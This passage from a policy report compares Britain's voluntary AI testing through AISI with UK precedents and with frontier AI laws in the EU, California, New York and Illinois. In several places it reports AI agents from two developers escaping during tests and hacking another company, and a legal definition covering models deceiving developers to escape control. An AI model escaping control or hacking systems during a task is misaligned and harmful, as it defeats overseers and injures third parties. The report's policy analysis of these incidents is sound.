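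In both quick cases, officials or advisers had also described the next legal step before voluntary oversight began. Mulley announced the notification regulations when he accepted the voluntary scheme, and Warnock had recommended a statutory authority eight months before the voluntary one existed. These early descriptions may have reflected what ministers already intended more than they caused what ministers did. A promise can also take a long time to fulfil, as Labour's firm promise on tobacco did, or lapse, as its promise on AI did.

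The existing 1974 Act probably saved years for genetic engineering, which needed only new regulations, whereas embryo research needed a new bill on a subject that split both main parties. The cyber bill could serve the same purpose for AI, but only for suppliers to essential services. The 1974 Act covered every employer, so it applied to a laboratory whether or not anyone used its products.

In both quick cases, someone other than the researcher also judged each proposal. The judges were only partly independent, because the MRC helped to run the licensing authority while funding embryo research, and company employees sat on the genetic engineering group. But both bodies still looked at specific experiments, whereas partners in the Responsibility Deal chose their own tasks and assessed their own progress.

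Five cases cannot show how often voluntary oversight leads to a law. Four of the five (80%) ended in a statute, but only two of the five (40%) did so within six years. Even if the cases had been picked at random, the usual 95% confidence interval for the second figure would run from about 5% to 85%. They were not picked at random, and people remember a voluntary body as a step towards a law when a law followed but tend to forget the others. Adding newspapers, which have had voluntary complaints bodies since 1953 and still have no compulsory regulator, would lower both rates.

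### How frontier AI differs

The two quick cases at least show how far a government can get in three years. By March 1988, three years after voluntary licensing of embryo research began, the government had held its consultation and published a White Paper with plans for a statutory authority. Three years after ministers named the genetic engineering advisers, compulsory notification had been in force for 16 months. By November 2026, three years after AISI began, ministers had proposed the October clause but had not yet held their consultation on frontier developers.

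Britain has less control over AI developers than it had over the biologists. Of the six companies that the genetic engineering group met in 1978, the two foreign ones, Pfizer and Searle, were American, but inspectors could enter their British laboratories. Most frontier models come from laboratories in the United States, where British inspectors cannot go. The MRC could also tell the scientists it employed to stop work and refuse to fund the others, whereas AISI does not fund the development of the models it tests. In September 2026 the White House kept developers from showing new AI models to AISI, but no foreign government had the power to keep British embryo researchers from showing their work to the licensing authority.

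Clarke told MPs in 1990 that scientists might move abroad if Britain banned embryo research. Most frontier AI developers are already abroad, so the equivalent risk is that they withhold their products from Britain. The Takeover Panel's methods don't transfer well to AI either, because a London banker who ignored the Panel could lose their career, while an American developer that ignores AISI would lose some expert advice and perhaps some goodwill.

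AI also changes much faster. Warnock's 14-day limit concerned a stage of human development, which does not change from year to year, and it was still the law more than thirty years later. At the five-month doubling time that Narayan gave for cyber tasks, the length of the tasks AI models can complete would grow 16-fold in the 20 months it took to introduce regulations on genetic engineering. Over the 68 months from voluntary licensing to the 1990 Act, it would grow more than 12,000-fold if the trend continued. The second figure is not a forecast, but it illustrates why a timetable that produced a good law on embryos could be far too slow for AI. The 1978 genetic engineering regulations are the better model for speed. They were short and relied on an existing Act, and their first requirement was that laboratories report what they were doing. Ministers replaced them once experience had shown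 what was missing.

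## Places that legislated before or while building expertise

While Britain waited, the European Union and three American states passed laws on frontier AI without a testing body like AISI. Their experience tests two claims in the British debate. Defenders of waiting expect a law to work badly if the state writing it lacks expertise. Critics reply that a state acquires expertise by passing a law, because it then needs people to enforce the law.

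### How the EU made general duties specific

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and its draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added some during negotiations that ended in December 2023. Sunak had warned of laws that date quickly, and this one needed a major addition before it passed. To cope, the EU put short, general duties in the Act and left the detail until later.

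Every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or attack, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the systemic risks.

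The Act gives little detail on how much evaluation is enough. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of that detail. Independent experts drafted it, taking comments from companies, academics and campaigners. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models are to write a safety framework, set in advance the level of risk they will accept, test each model against that level and send the results to the Commission's AI Office. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

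Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply to companies either way. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta refused but still has legal duties, unlike a company that leaves AISI's voluntary agreements.

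So the EU needed expertise to make its law usable, but it could get much of it from outsiders after passing the Act. This worked less well for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules for these systems depend on detailed technical standards, which were not ready in time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules, and most will now apply from December 2027 and the rest from August 2028, according to Forkast.

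In the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, Trein, who worked on the study, criticises the European framework more broadly as so heavy and politically difficult that it has proved hard to adjust to new evidence. The postponement supports that view. The Code is an exception, because the Commission can revise it without reopening the Act.

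### Hiring under a law

The EU's AI Office opened in 2024 and struggled to hire. In September 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff but no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, with low tax. Recruitment took months, so some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Only EU citizens could apply, and the office faced political pressure to balance nationalities.

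AISI's advantages over the AI Office included pay allowances and the ability to hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Its first £100 million was also more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, though one of the early recruits to the AI Office's safety unit had come from AISI.

The AI Office kept growing as its enforcement powers approached. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, it had more than 140 staff by spring 2026, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the office added 38 people to monitor AI companies just as enforcement began. By then it had also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the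 University of Oxford, and could consult a panel of 60 independent experts.

The law clearly created some capacity, since the Commission would hardly have hired a safety unit without duties to enforce. But AISI built a larger technical team without such a law. The AI Office also remains well short of the staff some observers think it needs. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

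This supports AISI's design more than it supports delaying a law. The AI Office's pay scales and nationality rules come from the Commission's general employment system, not the AI Act. Britain could have passed a law in 2023 and still hired on AISI's terms.

### The AI Office's powers and their first use

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a company to reduce a serious risk and, in extreme cases, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's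 parent.

The Commission began using its power to request information within a month. On 1 September it said it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on the summer's hacking incidents, including whether any victims were in the EU.

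Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Those requests had legal force, but as of 6 December the Commission had announced no formal investigation, fine or order to change a model.

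The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) both reported in October that the law's reach was in question. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legislators in 2023 had no example of an agent hacking another company during a test, so they had little reason to consider how the exemption would apply to one. If they had waited until 2026, they would probably have drafted the exemption more carefully.

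But the AI Office can require answers from both companies while lawyers argue about the exemption. British officials had to rely on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose.

### Mythos and the limits of a law on paper

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, while most European authorities could not. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, though it had not been able to test the model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* argues that the EU lacked a body that could deal with Anthropic as a technical equal. If so, this is the best evidence in the comparison for building expertise first.

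There are at least two other explanations. Anthropic had not released the model on the EU market, so most of the Act's duties may not have applied to it, and the AI Office would not have the power to demand access for another four months. American officials also blocked wider distribution of the model for security reasons, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. They may have been more willing to make an exception for Britain, a close intelligence ally, whatever they thought of AISI. AISI's expertise probably helped Britain get access, but the EU's lack of access doesn't show how much.

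European officials expected the law to help them get access to AI models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that once the powers took effect in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". Meanwhile, OpenAI had voluntarily offered the EU access to GPT-5.5, and Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

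### Three American state laws

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53, a less strict bill, exactly a year later. In between, a temporary group of experts wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. California also sought expertise before legislating, but the process took a year and needed no permanent institute.

All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

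| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Safety framework and report on each new model | Required | Required, with the same content as California's | Required, on California's model |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 in imminent danger |
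| Outside check | None required, but the company must disclose how far outsiders took part | As in California | Annual independent audit |
| Main enforcers | Attorney general and emergency services office | Attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | Attorney general and emergency management agency |
| Expertise the state needs | Staff who can compare a company's conduct with its own framework | The same, and enough to write further rules | Staff who can tell a good audit from a poor one |

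California can enforce part of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with almost no technical knowledge. Anyone can see that a company has published no safety framework or has launched a model without a report. A company also violates the law if it breaks its own framework, but this is much harder to prove, and the company can make it harder still by writing a vague framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the companies subject to it, so a large developer may worry more about its reputation than the fine.

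SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident already looks dated. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape control can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it had no duty to report the hack. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the law doesn't require the same review for the definition of an incident.

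New York is a clearer example of premature drafting. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while complaining that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Legislators had already agreed to amend it, and Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, nine months before the act was due to take effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* notes that the act's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are now identical to California's.

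A flawed early law does less damage if legislators can amend it before anyone has to comply. New York did this in about three months, partly because it could copy California's text. In how quickly it could amend a law, Britain is probably closer to New York than to the EU, where the Commission, member states and European Parliament all have to agree.

New York's law also builds state capacity directly, by creating an office to oversee frontier developers. The office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and will charge large developers a share of its running costs, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia entry on the law. Its budget can therefore grow with the industry, but it has yet to show that it can hire people who understand frontier models.

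Illinois is relying on private auditors instead. A pre-enactment version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* required auditors to have experience working with experts in frontier safety and barred developers from tying auditors' fees to the result. The trade group CCIA objected that no credible market of independent auditors yet existed, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. That may be true, but the audits do not start until 2028, and every large developer will then have to pay for one each year, which is a good reason to start an auditing firm. If too few competent firms appear, Illinois will have to choose between weak audits and another delay.

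Developers seem able to tolerate these laws. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published a governance framework designed to meet all three states' requirements. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, so leaving them would be expensive. Britain is a smaller market and could not assume that developers would tolerate a demanding law there. But it could copy duties that the companies already perform for the American states, which would add little to the companies' costs.

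### Federal testing without a safety statute

Like Britain, the US federal government has a testing centre but no frontier AI law. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for examining advanced models before release. The order left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models the framework covers, according to Crowell & Moring.

The difference is that officials can cut off the foreign customers of a company that displeases the government. That June, they used export controls against Anthropic. Those controls belong to trade law, and Congress did not write them to make AI companies submit to safety tests, but developers now know the risk when they decide whether to join the voluntary framework. In October, Lawfare, a legal publication, described the combination of the framework and the export controls as a de facto licensing system.

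This gives American testers the credible threat that AISI lacks, without a new statute. But it has serious drawbacks. Companies cannot look up what they must do to avoid a restriction, and officials can use the power for reasons unrelated to safety. It can also hurt allies, as Britain found when the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI.

Some members of Congress want ordinary legislation. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 that would require audits and incident reports under a single national standard. American experience therefore gives little support to the idea that voluntary testing is enough. Voluntary testing works better in the United States than in Britain partly because the US government has powers that the British government lacks.

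### Delayed models and the cost of regulation

British ministers feared that a law would make the country lose access to new AI models. The best evidence on this is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Its researchers listed 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They recorded whether each reached the EU and Britain at the same time as the United States and, if it didn't, used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

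Companies delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. The four-percentage-point gap amounts to about 15 models over eight years. Meta accounted for a disproportionate share, delaying or withholding about 26% of its models in the EU and 15% in Britain. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a broad index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although software developers there could use the model immediately.

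The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases (about 82%) mainly to regulation. Most of these involved data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. Euronews (2026) reports that companies often cite the Act, along with data protection and competition law, but companies have an interest in blaming rules they would like to weaken.

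The study only weakly supports Smith's argument against the October clause, because its figures mostly measure the effects of data protection law. The EU and Britain have broadly similar data protection laws, and GovAI thinks the EU's higher rate is probably due to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to AI. If so, both a rule and uncertainty about it can delay a model, and a clear duty on frontier developers might cause fewer delays than a vague one. A government that keeps promising an AI law without publishing a draft also creates uncertainty.

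The study cannot show that the AI Act is harmless, since the Act's general-purpose duties applied for only the last ten months of the data and the AI Office could not yet enforce them. It also measures only release delays, so it would miss a company that released a model on time but spent heavily on compliance or built its next office elsewhere. The reasons given for each delay are the researchers' judgements, because companies seldom publish a full explanation.

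In the first five months of 2026, by contrast, the four companies did not delay or withhold any public release in Europe, but they limited several powerful models to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier than European regulation. Britain cannot remove the American barrier by declining to legislate.

### Did these laws use British evidence?

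There is little sign that California, New York, Illinois or the EU used AISI's test results. SB 53's findings cite California's own expert group, its report and testimony to the state legislature. New York and Illinois then followed California. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, when AISI was a month old and had published no results.

British influence on SB 53 more likely came through diplomacy. The British government helped to start the practice of publishing safety frameworks when it asked companies to publish their safety policies for the Bletchley summit. According to the Californian findings, leading developers had already made these frameworks an industry practice, but some reported too little, so the state needed to make reporting compulsory. California thus made the practice a legal duty before Britain did.

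AISI may also have influenced foreign policymakers indirectly. It provided the secretariat for the first *International AI Safety Report*, which gave legislators in many countries a common summary of the science. European officials could also learn something about GPT-5.5's abilities from AISI's tests before they had tested the model themselves. TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* reported that when OpenAI offered the EU access to the model, AISI had already found that it performed about as well as Mythos Preview on cyber tasks.

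In future, AISI's work could regularly help companies comply with American law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. A company that has submitted its model to AISI can report AISI's involvement, and California does not need to employ any testers for this to work. The law also makes it easy to submit a model, because giving someone access mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment.

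### What the comparison implies for Britain

The case for waiting to legislate is strongest where a rule depends on technical detail. The EU had to postpone its high-risk rules because the standards were late. Its research exemption and California's definition of an incident both fit badly with the incidents of summer 2026, and legislators who had seen those incidents would have written better text.

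The case for building expertise first is much weaker for reporting duties. California wrote its duties with a temporary expert group, and New York fixed its own before they took effect. It is too early to call the laws effective. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the AI Office's powers for four months, so most of the evidence is about whether companies can comply, not whether officials can catch a company that lies.

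The EU's act led Brussels to build expertise, but more slowly than ministers did in London. Britain would therefore have been unwise to pass a similar act in 2023 and hope that a testing team would follow. By late 2025, however, ministers had a working institute and could draw on the text of California's SB 53. A British version would have given safety frameworks and incident reports to AISI's staff, who were better prepared than anyone in Sacramento to read them critically. Like SB 53 itself, it would not have required access to unreleased models.
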